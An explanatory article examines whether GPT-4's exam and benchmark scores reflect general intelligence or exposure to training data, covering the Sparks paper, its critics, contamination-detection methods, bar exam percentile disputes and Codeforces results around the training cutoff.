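# Does GPT-4 show general intelligence, or does it mainly do well on data like its training set?

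## What was claimed about GPT-4, and why is it disputed?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023. It passed many exams meant for people, some with marks near the top, and researchers immediately disagreed about what the marks meant. A team at Microsoft that had tested an early version saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Sceptics answered that GPT-4 had been trained on a large part of the public internet and did well on tasks which that material covered. The two sides disagreed about how GPT-4 produced its answers, and therefore about how well it would do on a task unlike anything in its training data.

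### How OpenAI made GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model went through a very large body of text and at each point gave a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusted the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, this amounts to pushing down the quantity

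$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which reaches zero only when the model gives every actual next token a probability of 1.

The formula doesn't specify how the model lowers $L$. It can do so by storing a passage, which lowers $L$ on that passage, or by learning a rule that many passages follow. For example, a model that can add will predict the digits after the equals sign even in sums it hasn't seen. A famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages is easy to store, but the sums on the web are far too varied to store one by one, so we should expect the model to both store passages and learn rules. The dispute therefore isn't settled by the fact that the model only predicts the next word in the first stage.

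In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judged the model's answers and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the answers they preferred. OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage. The two versions did equally well on average, so the ability these exams measured came mainly from pre-training.

OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-4's pre-training text. It mentioned public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies, but gave no further details, citing competition and safety. Nearly all of the text dates from before GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021, although the pre-training and post-training data both include a small amount of later material. Outsiders can't search the data for a particular question, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether GPT-4 was trained on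 it.

### One word problem, three ways

Suppose a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score and compare models, includes this problem: "A baker fills 6 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 57 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 144 − 57 = 87. If the problem or a close copy was also in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated. The model may then answer 87 by memorization, which means reproducing the example, or just its answer, as stored during training. A correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model can solve such problems.

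If the numbers change to 8 trays of 15 rolls, with 42 sold, the answer is 78, and the stored 87 no longer helps. A model that gets it right has achieved generalization, meaning success on an example that was not in the training data. This generalization is modest, because schoolbooks and homework sites contain many stories in which somebody multiplies and then subtracts. The renumbered problem is therefore within the training distribution, the range of texts and tasks, with their frequencies, that the training data represents. OpenAI deliberately included some problems of this kind in GPT-4's pre-training mix. They were part of the practice set for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that keeps its practice problems separate from its test questions.

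The final variation keeps the original wording but states that all the numbers are in base 9. "24" now means 2 × 9 + 4, or 22 in base 10, so six trays hold 132 rolls. "57" means 52, which leaves 80 rolls, written "88" in base 9. Researchers call a familiar task with one rule changed a counterfactual task, and bakery sums in base 9 are rare enough to count as out-of-distribution. A model that answers 87 has calculated in base 10 as usual. If it reliably answers such problems correctly, it has a method of multiplying and subtracting that doesn't depend on the numbers being in base 10.

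Memorization and generalization are best thought of as the ends of a scale, since many cases lie between the copied problem and the base-9 one (the same story with bagels, for example). Copying also comes in degrees. *DeTikZify* (2024), a study of models that write drawings as code in the graphics language TikZ, checked whether each run of one to ten successive tokens in a generated program also occurred in the training set. On runs shorter than seven tokens, the models were slightly less original than human programmers. On longer runs, most of which did not occur in the training set, they were more original. A version of GPT-4 was one of the two most original models, but its output was compared with a training set other than its own, so the result is not evidence of what GPT-4 had copied.

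Generalization also has degrees. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Microsoft tests of GPT-4, gave an example in an interview on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). He said that a neural network trained only on systems of linear equations with three variables will solve new systems with three variables but fail on four or five. A second network, trained on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia, will also solve systems with four and five. The first network hasn't memorized its answers, since it solves new systems, but it hasn't learned the general method. Bubeck thought the second network had to find principles that unify its varied training data, and suspected that the same had happened with GPT-4 on a vast scale. He gave no figures, and called the idea about GPT-4 a reasonable hypothesis.

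### The "Sparks" paper

Bubeck's group worked with GPT-4 for six months before its release, using an unrestricted version that OpenAI had not yet tuned for the public, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). In March 2023 the group published the 155-page paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. It took its definition from a 1994 public statement by researchers led by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. GPT-4 could meet this definition only in part, because its parameters stayed fixed after training and it therefore did not learn from experience.

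Bubeck explained that his group did not trust the usual benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen any of them during training. For example, GPT-4 could reproduce the hidden code that Google's large task suite, BIG-bench, carries so that people can detect whether it has leaked into training data. OpenAI confirmed in its own report that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training set, and it left the suite out of its results. Bubeck also thought the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and he was wary of tests meant for people. GPT-4 beat every human user of a website that offered a mock interview for software engineers at Amazon. But interviewers assume that a candidate will remember their work from one day to the next, and GPT-4 kept nothing between sessions.

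The researchers made up tasks that they thought nobody could have written before. In the best known, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for diagrams in mathematical papers. The result was crude and abstract, but it had a head, legs, a tail and a horn in sensible places. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Khaleej Times, the researchers then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, and it restored the horn. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spreading the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top as a flat base for the bottle and nail.

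The paper concluded that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields at a level "strikingly close to human-level performance" (quoted in Schreiner's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the news site The Decoder). It called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system, but said that GPT-4 could not do everything a human can, and it ascribed no motives or goals to the model. Schreiner summarized the paper as saying that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models, which is a much more modest claim than the title suggests.

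The group openly reported GPT-4's failures. In Bubeck's favourite example, GPT-4 was given the expression 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked to change one digit so that the total changed in a specified way. A person would try a digit, check the result and try another. GPT-4 wrote its answer token by token and could not go back, so it picked a digit more or less at random and then wrote a justification for the wrong choice. It also invented facts and made elementary mistakes when adding two numbers. It could not prove theorems that no human had proved, though later models have done so. Bubeck said that such a proof would be an unambiguous demonstration of intelligence.

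The unicorn is good evidence that GPT-4 had not simply stored a finished drawing, and the restored horn strengthens that evidence, because GPT-4 had to work on code that someone had just altered. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had a concept of a unicorn. Bubeck was sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, but he could not search the training data, and he said his team did not know exactly what was in it. Descriptions of unicorns and TikZ code for ovals and triangles are both common, and a system that recombined such parts fluently would draw a unicorn too. Improvised tasks also have the drawback of producing striking examples but no success rate.

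Other researchers objected both to the claim and to its presentation as a research paper. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning the research paper into a sales pitch, and noted that the paper's introduction acknowledges a subjective and informal approach. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois acknowledged "some interesting phenomena" in the paper but called its claims over the top. Microsoft, which ran the tests, also had a financial interest in the results because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

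The most damaging objection is that outsiders never had the version of GPT-4 that Bubeck's group used, so they could not repeat the experiments on it. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If someone ran the unicorn test on the public version and got a poor drawing, the group could blame the tuning, so the result would not count against their claim.

### Parrots and retrievers

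The best-known phrase on the other side, "stochastic parrots", is older than GPT-4. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, by probability and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language pairs forms (sounds or letters) with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so a model that learns from text alone has no way to learn the meanings. In their account, readers overlook this because they imagine a speaker who meant something by a fluent sentence, whether or not there was one. To explain high benchmark scores, they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions and found that the models had been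 relying on them.

This claim is partly about meaning, and no test score can refute that part, because a system could lack communicative intent and still solve the bakery problem correctly in any base. But the word "haphazardly" implies that such a system should make mistakes when a problem looks familiar but has an unfamiliar structure, which can be tested.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the most testable version of the sceptical view. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that language models do "approximate retrieval". Whereas a database returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a plausible continuation word by word, mixing text it has seen, so it cannot guarantee an exact copy of any of it. This process can produce both inventive and false answers. Kambhampati's position is stronger than the claim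 that models merely copy, because it predicts that a good approximate retriever should produce new things, such as a unicorn drawn in TikZ.

What it should not manage is a problem whose solution takes search. In 2023 Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, an old exercise in AI in which the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks through a sequence of legal moves. GPT-4 produced a correct plan 30% of the time, better than its predecessors. To find out where the improvement came from, the group gave the actions and objects other names and left the logic of the problem alone. Ordinary planning programs are indifferent to such a change. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. (Reasoning models, which train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have since come close to solving Blocks World under its ordinary names.)

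Kambhampati also explained the more favorable reports. He argued that some researchers had mistaken general knowledge about planning, such as a wedding checklist, for a plan that could be carried out step by step. In other cases, he said, a person who knew the solution kept prompting the model until it produced it. This resembles the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from his questioner's body language. When Kambhampati's group asked the model to check its own work, its results got worse because it accepted wrong plans and rejected correct ones. He still thought language models were valuable as a source of ideas, provided that a separate, reliable program checked those ideas.

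He wrote that if further training made a model better at planning, that would only turn planning into retrieval. Taken strictly, this is a weakness in his account, because it could explain away almost any success. He also noted that it can be hard to tell reasoning from memory in people. An interviewer who asked why manhole covers are round once learned something about how a candidate reasons, but now mostly learns whether the candidate has read lists of interview questions.

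### What would count for each side

If GPT-4 relied mainly on stored text, its scores should fall on questions written after September 2021, on questions with changed numbers, and most of all on questions with a changed rule or disguised names. It should also fail on longer problems, since long solutions are less likely to have a close match in the training data. If GPT-4 had learned general methods, its scores should hold up under all of these changes, or fall only as much as people's do. The comparison with people matters because most adults would make occasional mistakes in base 9, and those mistakes wouldn't show that they had only memorized subtraction.

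A single result can easily mislead, because a failure can come from a clumsy prompt or a harder question, and a success can come from test answers that leaked into the training data without anyone noticing. Two kinds of evidence are harder to dismiss. One is solving a previously unsolved problem, since the training data could not have contained the answer. The other comes from examining what the network computes internally. Schreiner mentioned an early case in which small networks that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello developed general, reusable "circuits", a sign that they had learned more than surface statistics. In 2023, it was unclear whether models of GPT-4's size did the same.

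Researchers with ordinary accounts can no longer rerun most of the published experiments on GPT-4, because OpenAI has retired the model. According to *Deprecations*, the company's retirement schedule, OpenAI removed the launch version from its API, the interface through which researchers and developers send questions to a model, on 26 March 2026. It removed the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for customers who need a retired model.

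The dispute has moved on to far stronger systems. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. By February 2026, Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the industry, accepted in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026) that the improvements were real, and that October he called the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy" in *🎯🦜* (2026). He attributed the improvements partly to systems that generate many answers and have other AI agents check them. Kambhampati had recommended a similar method for getting sound plans from a model he thought could not plan, with a strict external program as the checker. When such a combination succeeds, a further experiment with the checker switched off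 is needed to find out how much the language model contributed.

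## Had GPT-4 seen the test questions before?

GPT-4 had seen some of the test questions, and OpenAI acknowledged this when it published the exam scores. OpenAI used a simple text search of the training data to conclude that the overlap had hardly affected the results. Nobody outside the company could repeat the search, so confidence in that conclusion depends heavily on how much overlap such a search can find.

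### The scores

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on official past exams and on practice exams from commercial study books. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. GPT-4 reached at least the 99th percentile in the 2020 semifinal of the US biology olympiad. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, it answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

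Other results were poor. On Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, GPT-4 earned a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, but only 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, placing it between the 6th and 12th percentile.

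The contest results fit the sceptics' view, since people who write contest problems try to make them hard to solve from memory. They fit about equally well with Bubeck's explanation that GPT-4 could not go back and correct a bad start. Neither account obviously explains why GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature, a high-school exam on which it did no better than GPT-3.5.

### How OpenAI searched its training data

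OpenAI first removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text, leaving only letters and digits. For each question, it then picked three stretches of 50 characters at random, or took the whole question if it was shorter. If any of the three appeared anywhere in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

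The bakery problem with 6 trays of 24 rolls is 61 characters long without spaces and punctuation, so it contains 12 stretches of 50 characters, all of which include the 6, the 24 and the 57. Changing a single number in a copy would therefore always prevent a match, while an identical copy on a homework site would match however it was laid out.

The search could also flag questions that GPT-4 had not seen. OpenAI searched for each question and any accompanying passage, but not for the answer or, in some cases, the multiple-choice options. If an exam asks about a famous poem, the poem alone can trigger a match. That may be why OpenAI flagged 92% of the AP English Literature exam. OpenAI did not search the much smaller dataset from the human-feedback stage, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question.

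The share of flagged questions varied enormously from test to test:

| Test | GPT-4's score | Flagged as contaminated | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | 0% | 298 / 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 39% | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 163 / 170 | 35% | 165 / 170 |
| AP US History | 5 / 5 | 73% | 5 / 5 |
| Codeforces | 392 | 0% | 392 |
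| MMLU | 86.4% | about 0.6% | not reported |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 92.0% | about 1% | not reported |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 25% | 65.58% |

The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* counted 545.5 flagged questions out of 4,123 across the exams, or 13.2%. (The half question comes from a 150-question exam for which OpenAI said it had flagged 3%.) For most of the academic benchmarks, OpenAI checked a random sample of 1,000 questions. It also discovered the BIG-bench leak through this checking.

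For HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, OpenAI used a better safeguard than a text search by testing GPT-4 on questions that had never been public. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on these and 95.6% on the public validation questions, which OpenAI had excluded from training. If the public questions had got into the training data anyway and helped much, the two scores should have been further apart.

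GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K needs a different kind of caution, because its pre-training data included practice problems from GSM8K and from a harder benchmark called MATH. OpenAI held back some of these problems, so GPT-4 may or may not have trained on any given one. OpenAI recommended treating the score as falling between that of a model that has only seen a few examples in its prompt and that of a model tuned for the benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but OpenAI had GPT-4 write out a chain of thought before each answer and lists no such step for GPT-3.5. The 35-point gain therefore reflects a better model, practice on similar problems, and chain-of-thought prompting.

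### What the flagged questions did to the scores

Let $q$ be the share of flagged questions, $c$ the score on them and $u$ the score on the remaining questions. The overall score is $qc + (1-q)u$, so the flagged questions raise it above $u$ by

$$q\,(c - u).$$

When $q$ is small, even a large gap between $c$ and $u$ barely affects the overall score. On MMLU, $q$ is about 0.006, so even if GPT-4 had answered every flagged question correctly, those questions would have raised its score by less than a tenth of a point.

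HumanEval is more informative because OpenAI flagged a quarter of it. OpenAI did not print the score on the flagged tasks, but the other figures imply it:

$$c = \frac{67.0 - 0.75 \times 65.58}{0.25} \approx 71.3.$$

GPT-4 scored 5.7 points higher on HumanEval's flagged tasks than on the others, although including them raises its overall score by only 1.4 points. We'd expect this if exposure helped a little. But only 41 of the 164 tasks were flagged, so the gap amounts to between two and three tasks and could easily be luck.

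The LSAT gap is much larger and goes the other way. GPT-4 answered 25 of the 39 flagged questions correctly (64.1%), but 51 of the 61 clean ones (83.6%). Seeing a question in training is very unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the two groups must differ in some other way. Perhaps the flagged questions were harder. Chance may also have played a part. A gap this large would arise by luck about one time in thirty, and OpenAI's table allows the same comparison in more than thirty rows.

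Whatever its cause, the LSAT result is a reason for caution about all of these comparisons. Questions weren't randomly assigned to the training data, so the flagged ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. That difficulty could hide a real benefit from exposure, so a small gap on another exam doesn't prove that exposure didn't help.

Readers who want to check the table for themselves should know that one of its columns has a misleading label. The caption defines "degradation" as the clean percentage minus the contaminated one. For the LSAT that would be 19.5, but the table has 10.01%, which is what one gets from

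$$\frac{\text{clean} - \text{overall}}{\text{overall}} = \frac{83.61 - 76.00}{76.00}.$$

The same formula gives the −2.12% printed for HumanEval, but the difference described in the caption would be about −5.7. The printed figure understates the gap because the overall score already includes the flagged questions.

OpenAI concluded that contamination had not substantially distorted the results, because the degradation figures were generally small and were positive about as often as negative. This seems about right for copies that the search could find. The exams with the most flagged questions do not have suspiciously high scores as a group, and two of them, the AP English exams, are among GPT-4's worst.

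### Questions the search would miss

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's method of checking for test questions in the training data "superficial and sloppy", because it would miss a problem that appeared there with different names and numbers. They also found it suspicious that GPT-4 could solve easy Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff but not newer ones.

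Their objection affects both the percentages in the table and OpenAI's argument, which compares GPT-4's scores on flagged and clean questions. If many of the supposedly clean questions also had close copies in the training data, the two scores would be similar even if exposure had helped a great deal on both sets.

There were better methods than searching for identical characters. A program can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Searching for close embeddings finds many of the semantic duplicates that the simpler search misses, which are differently worded texts that teach a model enough to solve the test question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this raises the awkward question of how similar is too similar. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily work.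 Removing everything similar would eventually remove the subject itself, and a student who has worked through old exam papers hasn't cheated. So there is no single correct contamination rate, but OpenAI's rates are close to the lowest defensible ones because they leave out every reworded copy. The only overcounting comes from texts that merely share a passage with a test question.

### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

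The bar exam score is the most famous, and also one of the least likely to have been inflated by questions GPT-4 had already seen. OpenAI's search flagged none of the exam's questions. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, which was given ten months after its training cutoff. The legal researchers who ran the test used official multiple-choice questions they had bought, and paywalled material is less likely than free material to end up in a training set.

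Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the source of GPT-4's bar exam percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that OpenAI gave no source and that the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure does match a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than people who sit it in July. In Illinois in 2023, 43% passed in February and 68% in July.

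Martínez recalculated the percentile for more suitable groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time test-takers (287.6) from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. If we drop the people who failed, 31 of the remaining 69 are below GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

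The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Neither side disputes that GPT-4 passed comfortably, or that it did far better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez placed at the 2nd percentile of first-timers. But people who had failed the exam a few months earlier are a poor comparison group for judging whether GPT-4 does as well on it as practising lawyers, so I put more weight on the last row than on OpenAI's figure.

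Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The score varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a reminder that it was taking the bar exam. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. He had less confidence in the essay score. The graders had no official marking scheme and did not report any training in bar exam grading. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown.

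### Do exams measure the same thing in a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to comparing GPT-4 with lawyers even if it had seen none of the questions and everyone agreed on its percentile. They endorsed Emily Bender's point that exams designed for people lack construct validity when a language model takes them, meaning that the exams don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure.

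An exam tests only a sample of what a candidate knows, so examiners assume that someone who answers 200 legal questions well can also do related things that the exam leaves out, such as working out what a new court ruling means for a client. That assumption is acceptable for people, because few can pass by memory alone. A language model has read far more than any candidate, and AI Snake Oil argued that it can therefore get by with much shallower reasoning. Martínez compared GPT-4 to a candidate who takes a closed-book exam with the books open. The bar exam makes this problem worse because it rewards knowledge of the subject more than practical skill.

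This is a good reason not to infer from a bar exam score that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. It is a weaker reason to think that GPT-4 didn't reason at all, because we can't use an exam to rule out an ability if we can't use it to confirm one. The objection applies to low scores too. If 298 on the bar exam is weak evidence about GPT-4's legal ability, then 2 out of 5 in English Literature is weak evidence about its ability to read a poem. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals who use the models in their work, which would avoid the problem but take far longer than running an exam.

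### Testing for exposure from outside

Researchers without access to the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the Bing search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It reported contamination of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Finding a question online shows only that a model could have seen it, because the developer may have filtered out that page. The developer may also have trained on private data that no search engine covers.

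The other methods question the model itself. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer without having seen the question, but there are usually many possible wrong answers, and knowing the subject doesn't reveal which one the examiner picked. On MMLU, GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly 57% of the time, and ChatGPT 52%.

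The 57% figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that only 0.6% of MMLU was in the training data. But GPT-4 may have seen fewer than 57% of the questions, because some wrong options are easy to guess. If the other three options are 10, 20 and 40, the fourth may well be 30. To interpret the figure, we need to know how often an equally capable model would guess correctly on questions it had never seen.

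A more recent experiment comes closer to such a baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the same test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. The existing benchmarks included part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The new questions may simply have less predictable options, but one would expect this pattern if the older benchmarks had leaked into training.

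Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested whether naming a dataset would help GPT-4 reproduce its text. They gave GPT-4 the first part of an example, told it which dataset and which portion the example came from, and asked it to complete the text exactly. They then repeated the request without the name. One example began with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, WNLI, GPT-4 produced the correct next sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it expressed the same idea in other words.

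They took ten random examples from each of 14 portions of seven datasets. If GPT-4 reproduced at least one example exactly, or at least two almost exactly, they counted the whole portion as contaminated. By this rule, GPT-4 had been trained on the test or validation portions of AG News (news articles sorted by topic), XSum (news summaries) and WNLI. It had also been trained on the training portions of four datasets, which matters less because developers are allowed to use those.

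The method passed two sensible checks. When the researchers deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, the model reproduced at least one example from each. The method also detected GPT-4's exposure to the GSM8K practice problems, which OpenAI had admitted. Its reported accuracy of 14 out of 14 for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only shows that an automatic judge agreed with two human experts. The experts applied the same rule to the same completions, and they didn't know what was in the training data either.

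It can also give both false positives and false negatives. WNLI's second sentences typically replace a pronoun with the noun it might stand for, so a model could have written the sentence about the cat from the format alone. And ten examples are few enough that the test could miss memorization. If GPT-4 had memorized a tenth of a dataset, a random sample of ten would contain none of the memorized examples about 35% of the time.

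### A preference for the published order

It is unclear how often either of these methods wrongly flags a model that has not seen the test questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, designed a test with a known rate of false alarms. Benchmarks usually come as files with the questions in a fixed order, and for many benchmarks that order is arbitrary. If a model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable under the model than any other, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

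The researchers split the benchmark into $r$ blocks of consecutive questions. For each block $S_i$, they measured the log probability that the model gave to the questions in their published order, and subtracted the average over many random shuffles $\pi$ of the same questions:

$$s_i = \log p(S_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\, \log p(S_i^{\pi}).$$

For a model that has not seen the file, the $s_i$ should scatter around zero. A standard t-test then checks whether their average $\bar{s}$ is too far above zero to be chance:

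$$t = \frac{\bar{s}}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{r}},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the $s_i$. If the researchers set the threshold at 5%, they will wrongly flag about 5% of clean cases, as long as the published order really is arbitrary. Shuffling within blocks also makes the test cheap. A simpler version, which ranks the published order against 100 shuffles of the entire benchmark, can never give odds more extreme than about one in a hundred.

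To find out how much the test misses, Oren and colleagues trained a small language model with 1.4 billion parameters and planted ten test sets in its training data. They detected all seven sets that they had included ten or more times, but none of the three that they had included once. For each detected set, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most one in fifty billion. In further runs, the test began to detect sets at around four copies.

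They did not run the test on GPT-4. The test requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text. They applied it to openly available models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B and found little evidence of contamination. The test only detects a benchmark that was in the training data as a file, with its questions in order. It misses questions that were reworded or scattered over hundreds of homework sites, because these leave the model with no preference for any order.

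### Reinforcement learning can hide the traces

The outside tests gave clear signs of GPT-4's exposure to a few older language datasets and a strong hint of its exposure to MMLU. They are less informative about newer models. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) pointed out that researchers had validated many of the detection methods only on older benchmarks, not on the mathematics and coding benchmarks that developers now use to compare leading models. The training of reasoning models creates a further difficulty.

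Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger reasoning model. Its average score rose to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a copy trained only on other material. They then tested ten detection methods, scoring each by how often it could pick out the question the model had trained on when given one it had trained on and one it hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. The best method scored 89%, and a simple one based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer scored 75%.

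Next, they briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The best detection method dropped to 80% and the simple one to 61%. The model still kept most of its unearned advantage, scoring 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages on clean data. Detection got worse because most detectors look for higher confidence on questions a model has seen, and reinforcement learning had made this model almost as confident on questions it had not seen.

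The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a common technique that limits how far any one answer can change the model during reinforcement learning. When they turned off clipping, the simple method lost about 2 points instead of 14. Since many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, a developer could erase much of the evidence without intending to. Detection became steadily worse with more training steps, and the longest run in the study was only 156 steps, far shorter than the training of some open reasoning models.

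Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. The researchers trained a finished reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on benchmark questions with full chains of thought. Its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The model had become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, as well as on those it was trained on. Passing these contamination tests is therefore very weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the questions.

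## Did GPT-4 fail on problems published after its training cutoff?

GPT-4 solved hardly any of the contest problems that Codeforces published after September 2021, although it solved most of the easy ones from before that date. It did much better on new problems that were more routine.

Outsiders can make this comparison without seeing the training data because they need only dates. Codeforces has published problems steadily since 2010, and GPT-4 could have trained on the older ones but, apart from a small amount of later material, not on the newer ones. The cutoff therefore creates a natural experiment, dividing the problems roughly as an experimenter would. If the problems before and after it are otherwise alike, exposure during training is the best explanation for a difference in GPT-4's scores.

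### A break within a week

In March 2023 Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If a problem's age made no difference, the probability that all ten successes would fall on the ten old problems would be 1 in 184,756.

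AI Snake Oil then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. When the prompt contained a problem's title, GPT-4 also supplied a link to the contest it came from, and got the round number wrong by only one. (OpenAI had used recent contests to work out GPT-4's Codeforces rating, so this kind of memory did not inflate it.)

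Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. They submitted GPT-4's programs for almost 5,000 problems to the Codeforces judge, which accepts a program only if it passes every test within the time and memory limits.

| Difficulty | Solved at first attempt, up to Sept 2021 | Solved at first attempt, Oct 2021 to Nov 2023 | Solved at least once in five, up to Sept 2021 | Solved at least once in five, Oct 2021 to Nov 2023 |
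|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| Medium | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| Hard | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

On problems from 2022 and 2023, GPT-4 also failed earlier in testing. About nine in ten of its failures came on the first test, which is nearly always the worked example printed in the problem, compared with about half on problems from 2010. Few of the programs crashed or failed to compile, so GPT-4 was still writing valid code, but for the wrong algorithm. Asking it to explain its algorithm before coding raised its success on new easy problems from 11.5% to 16.2%, but its success on hard ones stayed at zero.

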